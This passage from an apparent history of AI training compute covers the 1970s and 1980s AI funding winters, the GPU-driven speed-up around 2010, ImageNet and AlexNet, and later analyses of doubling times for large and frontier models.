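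Learning did get some public money. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory, and ARPA's early programme included pattern recognition. ARPA also spent $3 million a year for five years from 1971 on a speech programme. It supported the Bakers' work at Carnegie Mellon, although their statistical approach was unusual there. ARPA ended the programme after a dispute over whether the systems had met their targets, and IBM continued the research at its own expense. Engineering schools also did much work on learning, which they called pattern recognition. AI budgets are therefore a poor guide to how much money learning received.

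### The disputed winter of the 1970s

Many histories of AI describe two "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. They usually date the first from 1974 to 1980 and trace it to a report that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote in 1973 for the UK's Science Research Council. Lighthill supported industrial automation and research on the brain, but opposed funding for a general science of machine intelligence that would join the two. In the usual account, British support then collapsed and American agencies began to question AI research more closely.

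Haigh argues that there was no general collapse. He writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. To test whether the field was shrinking, Haigh looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. That is growth of about 23% a year during what should have been the worst of the winter, compared with about 19% a year in the four years before. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

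Membership measures interest rather than funding, but American funding records do not show a collapse either. The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". The agency did attach new conditions, asking for interim reports and military uses, and it moved money away from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. These labs had been used to generous grants with few questions asked, and their members wrote many of the memoirs, which may explain the decade's bad reputation.

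The stricter conditions also had causes other than the Lighthill report, and the report may not have been the main one. According to the National Research Council, Congress restricted military research funding in November 1969 to projects with a direct military use. Haigh dates such a law to 1973, the same year as the report. If the earlier date is right, the pressure on American laboratories began four years before the report. Saul Amarel, who later ran the agency's computing office, said of the Lighthill report that "it didn't affect this country".

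Haigh's case is convincing for the United States and for the size of the research community. It is weaker for Britain, because neither SIGART's membership figures nor ARPA's grants measure what British laboratories lost. There is also no annual series for American AI funding in the 1970s to compare with the membership figures.

### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Its builders interview the specialists, write their knowledge as rules, run test cases and correct the rules that give wrong answers. Unlike in machine learning, people make every correction by hand. Stanford's MYCIN, begun in 1972, used such rules to help doctors diagnose blood infections.

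Companies became interested in expert systems when these appeared to save money. The computer manufacturer DEC used XCON, which started with 480 rules, to check and complete customers' orders. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Entrepreneurs founded start-ups to sell expert-system software and expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

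Governments joined in because they feared competition from Japan. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost roughly $400 million, aimed to build computers that could reason logically and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had done most to promote expert systems, warned that the United States would lose its lead in computing without massive public investment. Britain started the Alvey programme, and European governments set up a joint programme called ESPRIT.

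The American response was larger than the project that provoked it. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA (formerly ARPA) spent an extra $1 billion on computer research through its Strategic Computing Initiative, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history the agency commissioned and then stopped funding. Only part of the money was for AI. The programme also covered chip manufacturing and new computer designs, in the hope that together they would produce machines that could see, hear, speak and think.

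Figures from the National Research Council show how quickly US federal funding for AI rose, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Other federal AI funding | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Total | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Very little of this growth reached training runs. Strategic Computing's best-known learning system was ALVINN, which came from Carnegie Mellon's DARPA-funded self-driving vehicle project. The programme aimed for computers that could run ten billion instructions a second, fast enough to complete ALVINN's entire training in about one second.

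The term "AI winter" dates from the boom. At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, start-ups closed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the AI label. Much of this had happened by the end of the decade. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Expert systems were costly to maintain because someone had to revise the rules whenever products or practices changed, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its own. At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up its flagship project to build a self-driving land vehicle. It later replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing for scientific problems.

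This second winter affected companies earlier and more severely than public research. Total federal funding for AI was at its highest level in the series in 1988, when the Lisp machine market was already failing. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic research on AI, later fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. According to Haigh, attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986 and reached its low point in about 1999, but there was no sign that universities stopped teaching the subject. Expert systems also remained in use, and the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of $250 million a year for the North American market.

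### Looking for the winters in the compute record

OpenAI's analysts concluded that periods of excitement and AI winters had only "a small effect" on training compute. But even the 19 systems in the later study are too few to test that conclusion properly.

A winter could have cut spending per run by 90% without causing a clear dip in the data, because those 19 systems are scattered so widely around the trend line. Date explains 77% of the variation in their log compute. If the systems were spread evenly over the 58 years, the remaining 23% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, so a typical system could easily be 35 times above or below the line. A seven-year winter would contain only two or three systems. With two, their average would have to be more than two orders of magnitude below the line before chance became an unlikely explanation.

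A lasting change of pace is much easier to detect in the record. If the boom of the 1980s had started the growth rate seen after 2010, compute would have been almost five orders of magnitude above the old trend within ten years, and two or three systems would have been enough to reveal it. No such rise occurred. LeNet-5 was on the old trend line in 1998, after federal AI funding had more than doubled in the 1980s and DARPA had cut its basic research in the 1990s.

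There are also good reasons to expect little connection between AI funding and the size of training runs. Most of the money paid for symbolic work. Budget cuts tend to reduce the number of researchers and projects, but the researchers who remain can still use the newest computer in the department. Companies also did some of the most important learning research. Bell Labs developed its digit readers, and IBM its backgammon program, after the expert-systems boom had begun to fail.

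## Why growth sped up around 2010

In 2010 a research group in Lugano, Switzerland, trained neural networks on a desktop computer with a graphics card made for video games. The group used the same 60,000 handwritten digits that LeNet-5 had been trained on in 1998. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports more than 10¹⁵ weight adjustments per trained network. At about six operations per adjustment, that is over 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 2,400 times LeNet-5's total. Twelve years of growth at the old pace would have given a factor of about 100.

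Graphics cards provided the computing power. But a bigger network is worth training only if there are enough examples and a training method that still works at that size. Researchers had both by 2012.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

The units in a layer can compute their weighted sums independently, so many small processors can work on a layer at the same time. Training programs also handle examples in batches, which turns a layer's work into one matrix multiplication, a table of examples times a table of weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units and a batch of 192 examples, the forward pass requires 192 × 11,008 ≈ 2.1 million separate sums, each of 4,096 products. The backward pass adds two more matrix multiplications of the same size.

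An ordinary processor, or CPU, devotes much of its area to fetching data quickly and deciding what to do next, which suits a long chain of varied instructions. A GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used an Nvidia GTX 280, which had 240 small processors. They note that power use was limiting the clock speed of single CPUs, so manufacturers were adding more cores to each chip. New hardware therefore helped most with work that could be split into parallel pieces.

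Copying data to and from a graphics card is slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on one, copying took up most of the roughly 20 milliseconds. They reduced this time by keeping the network's parameters on the card throughout training and sending over the examples in large blocks.

Researchers had tried running small neural networks on GPUs by 2005, but the cards were awkward to program. Cireşan and colleagues explain that until 2007, programmers had to recast the whole problem as graphics operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people write programs for its cards in a language similar to C.

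### How much faster the cards were

Raina and colleagues tested deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. A graphics card trained their smallest network 13 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. It trained their largest, which had 45 million parameters, 73 times as fast, cutting the time for a million examples from 35 hours to 29 minutes. For a four-layer network with 100 million parameters, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. The deep belief networks they found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters.

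The largest speed-ups were partly due to the CPU's inefficiency with large matrices. Between the second and third of the four test sizes, the number of parameters rose about ninefold, and the CPU's time per parameter more than tripled while the card's fell slightly. For networks built from many small matrices, the card was only about ten times as fast as the CPU.

The Lugano group measured a 40-fold speed-up on handwritten digits. Its best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights and trained for 114 hours, which would have been about six months without the graphics card. The training method was ordinary backpropagation. Before each pass, the program slightly rotated, stretched and distorted the digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, against 39 for the best published method. That difference is too small to show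 that the network was more accurate, but the experiment does show that a plain method could match far more elaborate ones if it had enough compute. The researchers concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained convolutional networks on a graphics card 10 to 60 times faster than on a CPU. A newer card made the program another two to three times faster. By then they had four cards in one machine.

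In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) went on to train several networks for each task and average their answers. With 35 networks, they reached 0.23% error on the handwritten digits, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. Their error on photographs of traffic signs was 0.54%, half the human rate. They also trained on nearly a million handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 categories and cut the best previous error from 10.0% to 6.5%. Training a network for that task took a few days on a graphics card, but would have taken more than a year on a CPU.

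The same paper estimates that desktop processors became 60,000 times faster between 1991 and 2011, and that graphics cards (GPUs) added another factor of 50 to 100. A 50-fold improvement takes about 11 years at the pace of Moore's law, but researchers who switched to GPUs got it as soon as they rewrote their programs.

### Enough labelled pictures

More compute was of limited use with small datasets. In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues widened a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images. Increasing the number of filters per layer from 100 to 300 reduced the error from 20.3% to 19.5%. Using 400 filters brought no further improvement, and training took eight times as long as with 100.

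Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng set out to build a much larger collection by finding pictures for the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They first thought of paying undergraduates to check the images. In *Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk, Fei-Fei and Deng reproduce the estimate that ruled this out, for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, three people checking every image and a speed of two images per second:

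40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 19 years

Labelling the images for the ImageNet dataset would have taken one person 19 years of nonstop work, so the researchers used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. There, 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled images between 2007 and 2010. The dataset had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories when Deng and colleagues first described it in *ImageNet* (2009). By August 2014 it had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

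From 2010, the ImageNet project ran an annual contest on a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, the older contest that inspired it, had about 20,000 images in 20 categories that year. ImageNet contestants submitted five guesses per test image, and the main score, the top-5 error, was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

### Making deep networks trainable

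Backpropagation works poorly in deep networks if the correction fades as it passes back through the layers. At each layer, the calculation multiplies the correction by the slope of the function that a unit applies to its weighted sum. This function was usually an S-shaped curve such as tanh, whose slope is close to zero for large positive or negative sums. If the slope averaged 0.3, seven layers would shrink the correction to 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002 of its original size. The weights also scale the correction, so its size is harder to predict in real networks than in this example.

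A rectified linear unit (ReLU) uses a simpler function:

f(x) = max(0, x)

ReLU's slope is exactly 1 whenever its input is positive, however large. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, once with ReLU and once with tanh. The ReLU version reached 25% training error six times faster. They took ReLU from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton.

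Large networks can also overfit, meaning they memorize the training examples and do badly on new ones. Dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012, counters this by switching off each unit in a layer with probability one half every time an example goes through. Because any of the other units may be off, each unit has to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stay on, and the program halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps the network needed.

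Researchers could train deep networks without ReLUs or dropout. In 2010, the Lugano group trained a network with nine hidden layers using tanh and no dropout, relying on distorted images to prevent overfitting. ReLUs reduced the computation needed for training, while dropout increased it but allowed researchers to use networks that would otherwise have been too big for their data.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, combined these techniques in AlexNet, which they entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet has 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. Five convolutional layers detect patterns in the image, and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, turn those patterns into probabilities for the 1,000 categories. All but the last layer use ReLUs, and two of the fully connected layers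 use dropout.

Their Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the units on each of two cards. The halves exchanged data only at certain layers, to limit the time spent copying. A version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, which fit on one card, had a top-5 error rate 1.2 percentage points higher.

Training took about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, over five to six days. The program cut a random 224 × 224 pixel square from each 256 × 256 image and sometimes mirrored it. With 32 × 32 positions and two orientations, each image had 2,048 variants. The network still overfitted substantially without dropout.

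AlexNet's winning error rate, usually quoted as 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up, came from averaging seven networks. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points, and the average of five had 16.4%. To reach 15.3%, the team added two networks that they had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% as the result with the contest's own data, which is the fairer comparison with the runner-up, a team from Tokyo that used hand-designed image features. The compute figure in the historical databases, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, covers only one network, so the winning entry took more than five times as much.

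| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Hand-designed features had nearly stopped improving. The best entry that used them in 2012 did no better than the 2011 winner, although the test images and some categories had changed. In 2013, the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task, and the organizers retired the classification contest after 2017.

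Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the size of their network was limited by the memory on their GPUs and the training time they were willing to tolerate. Their experiments suggested that faster GPUs and bigger datasets could improve their results. Researchers with more money could buy more GPUs instead of waiting for faster ones.

### 2010 or 2012?

Sevilla and colleagues date the deep learning era from 2010 rather than from AlexNet, arguing that earlier systems already had the features people associate with it.

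Their evidence on size is mixed. It includes a 100-million-parameter network from 2009 by Raina and colleagues, which was larger than AlexNet, but also a face detector from 2001 that was not a neural network. Their evidence on depth is stronger, since the Lugano group's deepest network of 2010 had nine hidden layers and AlexNet had seven. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs as early as 2006.

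Deep networks had also beaten established methods on handwriting and traffic signs before AlexNet. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues outperformed competing methods on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Speech researchers held a workshop on deep learning in 2009, and by 2012 four leading speech laboratories had jointly predicted that it would bring major advances. Speech recognition had therefore turned to deep learning before AlexNet's ImageNet result that autumn.

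The case for 2012 is that AlexNet succeeded on a harder task than earlier systems had, and that most computer vision researchers changed their methods only afterwards, as the contest entries show. The earlier successes in vision involved tiny images, mostly of one centred object: 28 pixels across for digits, 32 for CIFAR-10 and 48 for traffic signs. ImageNet has ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. If an era begins when its method becomes standard, 2012 or 2013 is the better date for vision.

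Starting the era in 2010 rather than 2012 barely changes the doubling time for compute. The 2022 study lists only seven systems from 2010 and 2011, too few to favour either start date. The better date depends on whether the era is defined by when researchers had the means to use far more compute (2010) or when most of them had a reason to (2012).

### How compute outran Moore's law

A rough comparison between a typical training run of 2009 and AlexNet shows where the extra compute came from. The 2009 run is the earlier example of a run on a desktop computer that falls on the fitted trend line, and the figure for AlexNet is OpenAI's estimate.

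| | Typical run, 2009 | AlexNet, 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed achieved per chip | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 5.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 52× |
| Number of chips | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| Training time | 5.6 hours | 5.5 days | 24× |
| Training compute | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 2,500× |

At the old pace, compute would have risen about threefold in those three years. AlexNet was large for 2012, so the typical increase was smaller, but the same three factors were available to everyone. The 52-fold speed-up is also in line with those the Stanford and Lugano groups measured.

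A laboratory can switch from CPUs to GPUs only once. In the deep learning era, compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, roughly three times the earlier yearly factor of 1.5. A single 50-fold gain can supply that extra growth for about three and a half years. Laboratories switched at different times, which would have spread the gain over several years and made the trend line steeper without an obvious jump. This may be why the record shows no sharp break at either 2010 or 2012.

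The length of a training run is also limited. A researcher who waits a week for a result can perhaps wait a month, but few will wait a year, especially if a faster card will be on sale by then. Once most groups had GPUs and were running them for days or weeks, much of the further growth had to come from spending money to use more chips at once.

Training budgets had plenty of room to grow because they were so small. AlexNet was trained for about five and a half days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, and the standard version of that card sold for about $500 at launch. If the cards last three years, such a run uses up about $5 of their value, plus a similar amount in electricity. That budget could grow a thousandfold and still fit within an ordinary research grant. Runs were also cheap in the decades before 2010, but this did not lead to rapid growth because researchers had little evidence that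 larger runs would give better results until AlexNet and its successors provided it.

### The first corporate money

Google started using far more hardware before AlexNet. In 2011 Andrew Ng, who had co-written the 2009 Stanford paper, helped start the project that became Google Brain. Its best-known early experiment trained a network on unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos. The paper on this experiment, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012), argued that researchers had been shrinking their datasets and models to keep training times practical, and that this prevented networks from learning complex features. The experiment used images of 200 × 200 pixels, when 32 × 32 was typical, and a network with about a billion connections.

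The training ran for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Some units learned to respond to human faces and others to cats, although the training data had no labels for either. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* (2012), a post on the blog Educating Silicon, credited the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem".

GPUs soon made the experiment much cheaper to run. In 2013 Ng and colleagues at Stanford and Nvidia described a system in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (commercial off-the-shelf, high-performance computing) that trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each. With 16 machines, it could train a network with 11 billion parameters. Nvidia later put the cost of Google's cluster at $5 million and that of the three machines at $33,000. The comparison favors the GPUs, because Nvidia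 was selling the cards and Google's general-purpose servers could do other work afterward. Even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the saving was large enough for a university to afford experiments of this size.

Companies also competed for the few people who knew how to train such networks. After the 2012 contest, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, with no products or other staff, and auctioned it. Google outbid Baidu, Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind, reportedly paying $44 million, and announced the purchase in March 2013. That December, Facebook hired Yann LeCun to lead a new AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind itself in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, and Baidu hired Ng that May.

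Companies paid these sums for expertise, and the sums were far larger than what anyone was spending on training runs. The reported price of DNNresearch would have bought about 88,000 graphics cards of the kind used to train AlexNet. A company that paid that much for three researchers could give them a thousand times AlexNet's hardware for about $1 million more.

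## Company budgets and the large models that began in 2015

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to nil. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's networks for about four weeks on 50 GPUs, or roughly 1,400 GPU-days, compared with 11 GPU-days for AlexNet three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues start the large-scale era with AlphaGo, which they treat as the first of a group of company-built systems that used far more compute than the existing trend implied.

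The gap between large and ordinary models narrowed between 2016 and 2022. In the paper's fit for that period, the line for ordinary models starts at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the line for large models at 4 × 10²¹, about 1,300 times higher. By early 2022 the lines had reached 2 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³, a ratio of 30. This narrowing may be why the paper gives the gap as 10- to 100-fold in its abstract but as two to three orders of magnitude in its conclusion. The two trends could not both last, because at the fitted rates the lines would cross in 2027 and ordinary models would then use more compute than large ones.

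### How companies could train them

Training a model on hundreds or thousands of chips requires dividing the work among them. The simplest way is to give every chip a copy of the network and a share of each batch of examples, then average the corrections the chips compute. This fails when the network is too big for one chip's memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Nvidia's V100 chips had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would have filled 11 of them. Developers of such models also split the network, for example by putting different groups of layers on different chips.

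The chips then have to exchange results constantly, which requires fast connections and software that keeps them all busy. Sevilla and colleagues note that this work often takes a dedicated engineering team, and that mistakes are hard to correct once a big run is over. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but decided that retraining would cost too much.

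Google also had its own chips. It announced the tensor processing unit (TPU) in May 2016, after using it in its data centres for about a year. Much of the chip is a grid of multipliers for matrix multiplication. Google designed the first version to run trained networks and the second, from 2017, to train them as well. To train AlphaZero, its 2017 program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, DeepMind used about 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network's weights using the results.

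This division of labour shows how much of the compute went into producing data. ImageNet had needed 49,000 people to label pictures, but a program that plays against itself can use extra chips to generate more training examples. TD-Gammon had also learned through self-play in the early 1990s, on a far smaller scale.

DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, has enough detail to estimate both parts of the total. The larger of its two networks had about 17 billion connections. Over 40 days the program played 29 million games against itself, running the network 1,600 times before each move. If a game lasts 200 moves, the games took

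2 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,600 × 200 × (29 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The program adjusted its weights on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions, which took

6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.1 × 10⁶) × 2,048 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Playing the games therefore used nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them. Any history of this period depends heavily on whether its estimates include the games.

### What the flagship models cost

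Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II) at $12 million, and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. Another estimate puts the cost of cloud computing for T5, a Google language-model project, at $10 million. Sevilla and colleagues, who collected these figures, warn that they are rough because nobody outside the companies knows what they spent.

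At 30% utilisation, training GPT-3 with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 2.3 million V100 hours, so the cost estimate implies a price of $2 per chip-hour, which is plausible for rented chips. A company that owns its chips would pay less, and later cost studies count only the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up.

The drop in the estimates from $35 million to $12 million to $4.6 million does not mean that large runs were getting cheaper. An older comparison gives AlphaGo Zero two-thirds of GPT-3's compute. If that is right, the $35 million and $4.6 million estimates imply that an operation cost 11 times as much in 2017 as in 2020, while chips improved only two- to threefold per dollar over that time. Most of the difference must then come from the estimators' assumptions about hardware and prices.

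AlexNet's final training run used perhaps $10 worth of hardware and electricity. Even if GPT-3 cost only a tenth of the estimate, OpenAI spent tens of thousands of times as much on it.

Companies paid for large models for different reasons. AlphaGo and AlphaStar brought DeepMind much publicity, including a documentary film, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that such flagship projects form a separate category, with larger budgets than the rest of the field, but say this is hard to distinguish from a continuation of the existing trend without inside knowledge.

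### Drawing the line between large and ordinary models

The researchers first picked out the large models by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. They settled on the score they had already used to discard unusually small systems. From 2016 onward, a system counts as large-scale if it scores at least 0.76, meaning it is at least 0.76 standard deviations above systems from around the same time.

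A threshold of 0.76 is fairly low. The scatter in log compute after 2016 is about 1.3 orders of magnitude, so a score of 0.76 corresponds to roughly ten times the typical compute of the time. The rule selected 20 of 83 systems, or 24%. In a normal distribution, 22% of cases lie above 0.76, so the rule would have selected nearly as many systems if there had been only one population of models with a wide spread.

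A clear gap between the groups would be better evidence, but the data do not have one. The paper lists 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side, among them OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, the image generator DALL-E and the poker program Libratus. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers repeated the fit with lower thresholds:

| Minimum score for a large model | Large models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Ordinary models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
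|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 (4.9 to 9.9) |

Elsewhere the paper reports central estimates of 9.9 months for 16 large models and 10.7 months for 19, so "about 10 months" is a fair summary. But the intervals are wide, as a doubling time of 7.6 months means a tripling every year and one of 21.9 months means annual growth of less than 50%. The intervals for large and ordinary models also overlap, and the researchers say the slower growth of the large models may be noise.

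They also argue for two trends because the line for ordinary models continues smoothly through 2016. Compute doubled every 5.3 months before then and every 5.9 months after, and the later line starts where the earlier one ends, at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the earlier line includes every system while the later one leaves out the largest quarter, which weakens the argument. With all systems included, the later line starts about three times higher and has a doubling time of 6.7 months. That would be a small step up in 2016, well within the scatter.

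If the large models did grow more slowly, there are several possible causes. Graphics cards were scarce from 2020, and in 2021 they sold for up to three times the recommended price in Germany and Austria. Building clusters for very large runs took expertise that few teams had. Companies may also have kept their biggest models secret. Budgets were another limit. OpenAI had received $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, enough for about a hundred runs at GPT-3's estimated cost, but it also had to pay for all its other experiments. Most of these obstacles could ease with time, so a slowdown between 2016 and 2022 was weak evidence about growth in later years.

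### Why the published doubling times disagreed

Before the 2022 paper, there were two very different estimates of how fast training compute was growing. Amodei and Hernandez reported a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to their list and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. His main evidence was that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. At that pace, compute would double every four and a half years.

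Sevilla and colleagues explain the contradiction by saying that both analyses drew one line through two groups. To test this they split their own data at AlphaZero, in December 2017:

| Systems | Doubling time, September 2012 to December 2017 | Doubling time, December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Ordinary | 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 months (3.1 to 6.0) |
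| Large | 3.0 months (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6) |

For all systems up to AlphaZero, the estimated doubling time of training compute is 3.7 months, close to the 2018 result. If the largest models follow a separate trend, this line is steep because it starts with ordinary models and ends with DeepMind's very large ones, while Lyzhov's is flat because it starts with one of those very large models and the rest of the field had only just caught up by 2020.

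The table supports this. Over the whole period from AlexNet to 2022, compute for all systems doubled every 5.7 months, which is slower than in either half. This can happen only if the trend line drops between the halves. The first fit ends at 10²¹ FLOP, and the second starts a month later at 5 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold drop. A handful of very large systems near the end of the first period would produce such a drop, while a single steady trend would not.

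But the fit for ordinary models also falls about fivefold at the same point, so part of the drop comes from fitting lines to short, noisy stretches of data. Compute for large models doubled every three months until late 2017 and every nine months afterward. This looks more like a sudden jump in budgets, followed by several years in which companies adjusted to it, than a steady trend.

Much of the disagreement also depends on how to count AlphaGo Zero's compute. In Epoch AI's current list, GPT-3 used 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. That is almost exactly the compute needed to adjust its weights, so the current entry seems to leave out the compute used to play its training games, which the older figures included.

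The choice changes both of the earlier findings:

| Comparison | Doubling time with the games | Doubling time without the games |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) to AlphaGo Zero (2017) | about 3 months | about 6 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) to GPT-3 (2020) | about 53 months | about 3.5 months |

If the computing used for the games is excluded, AlphaGo Zero lies on the ordinary six-month trend drawn from AlexNet, and the stall that followed disappears. Comparing two systems is a crude test, and the 2018 analysis used 15, several of which grew quickly for other reasons. Still, AlphaGo Zero had a large influence on both results.

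The games belong in the total by the usual definition, because they were part of the final training run and the network could not have learned without them. But including them makes the comparison with GPT-3 somewhat unfair. People had already written the text GPT-3 learned from, so producing it added nothing to OpenAI's training compute.

### The frontier, re-analysed in 2024

Two years later Epoch AI returned to the question with three times as many compute estimates. It replaced the score with a simpler definition, calling a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. By this definition, frontier training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Using any cut-off from the top 1 to the top 20 made little difference.

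To find out whether growth had been steady, the analysts compared four shapes on a logarithmic scale: a straight line, a line with a kink where the slope changes, a line with a sudden jump, and a curve that steepens continuously. More flexible shapes always fit somewhat better, so they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes flexibility:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here *k* is the number of adjustable values in the shape, *n* is the number of models, and *L* measures how probable the data are if the shape is right. A lower score is better, and by convention a difference of more than 10 is strong evidence for the lower-scoring shape. The analysts ran the comparison with and without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind Go program from 2017.

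| Shape | BIC, all frontier models | Recent growth per year | BIC, without the two AlphaGo systems | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 239.3 | 5.3× | 222.4 | 5.3× |
| Kink | 201.4 | 3.3× | 201.5 | 4.2× |
| Jump | 195.1 | 4.4× | 203.2 | 4.8× |
| Steepening curve | 276.1 | – | 261.6 | – |

Either way, the straight line fits clearly worse than the kinked one, so frontier growth probably slowed. The best estimate for the date of the kink is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019 if the AlphaGo systems are excluded. The steepening curve fits worst of all, which is evidence that frontier growth was not speeding up.

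A jump fits the data best when the two AlphaGo systems are included, but a kink without a jump fits slightly better when they are left out. Their very high values just before the break make the earlier growth look faster and the later growth slower, so including them lowers the recent rate in the kinked fit from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI excluded them as untypical of modern machine learning because most of their compute was used to simulate games. The exclusion is reasonable for forecasting language models, but it also removes much of the evidence for a discontinuity, because these systems were central to the case for a separate era.

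The slowdown is less certain than the BIC scores suggest. The analysts also fitted each shape to nine-tenths of the models and measured how well it predicted the rest. When they excluded the AlphaGo systems, the average squared error was 0.53 for the straight line and 0.51 for the kinked line, a negligible difference. For notable models as a whole, the straight line had the best BIC and there was no sign of a break. Epoch AI says it is not confident in its reading of the frontier data.

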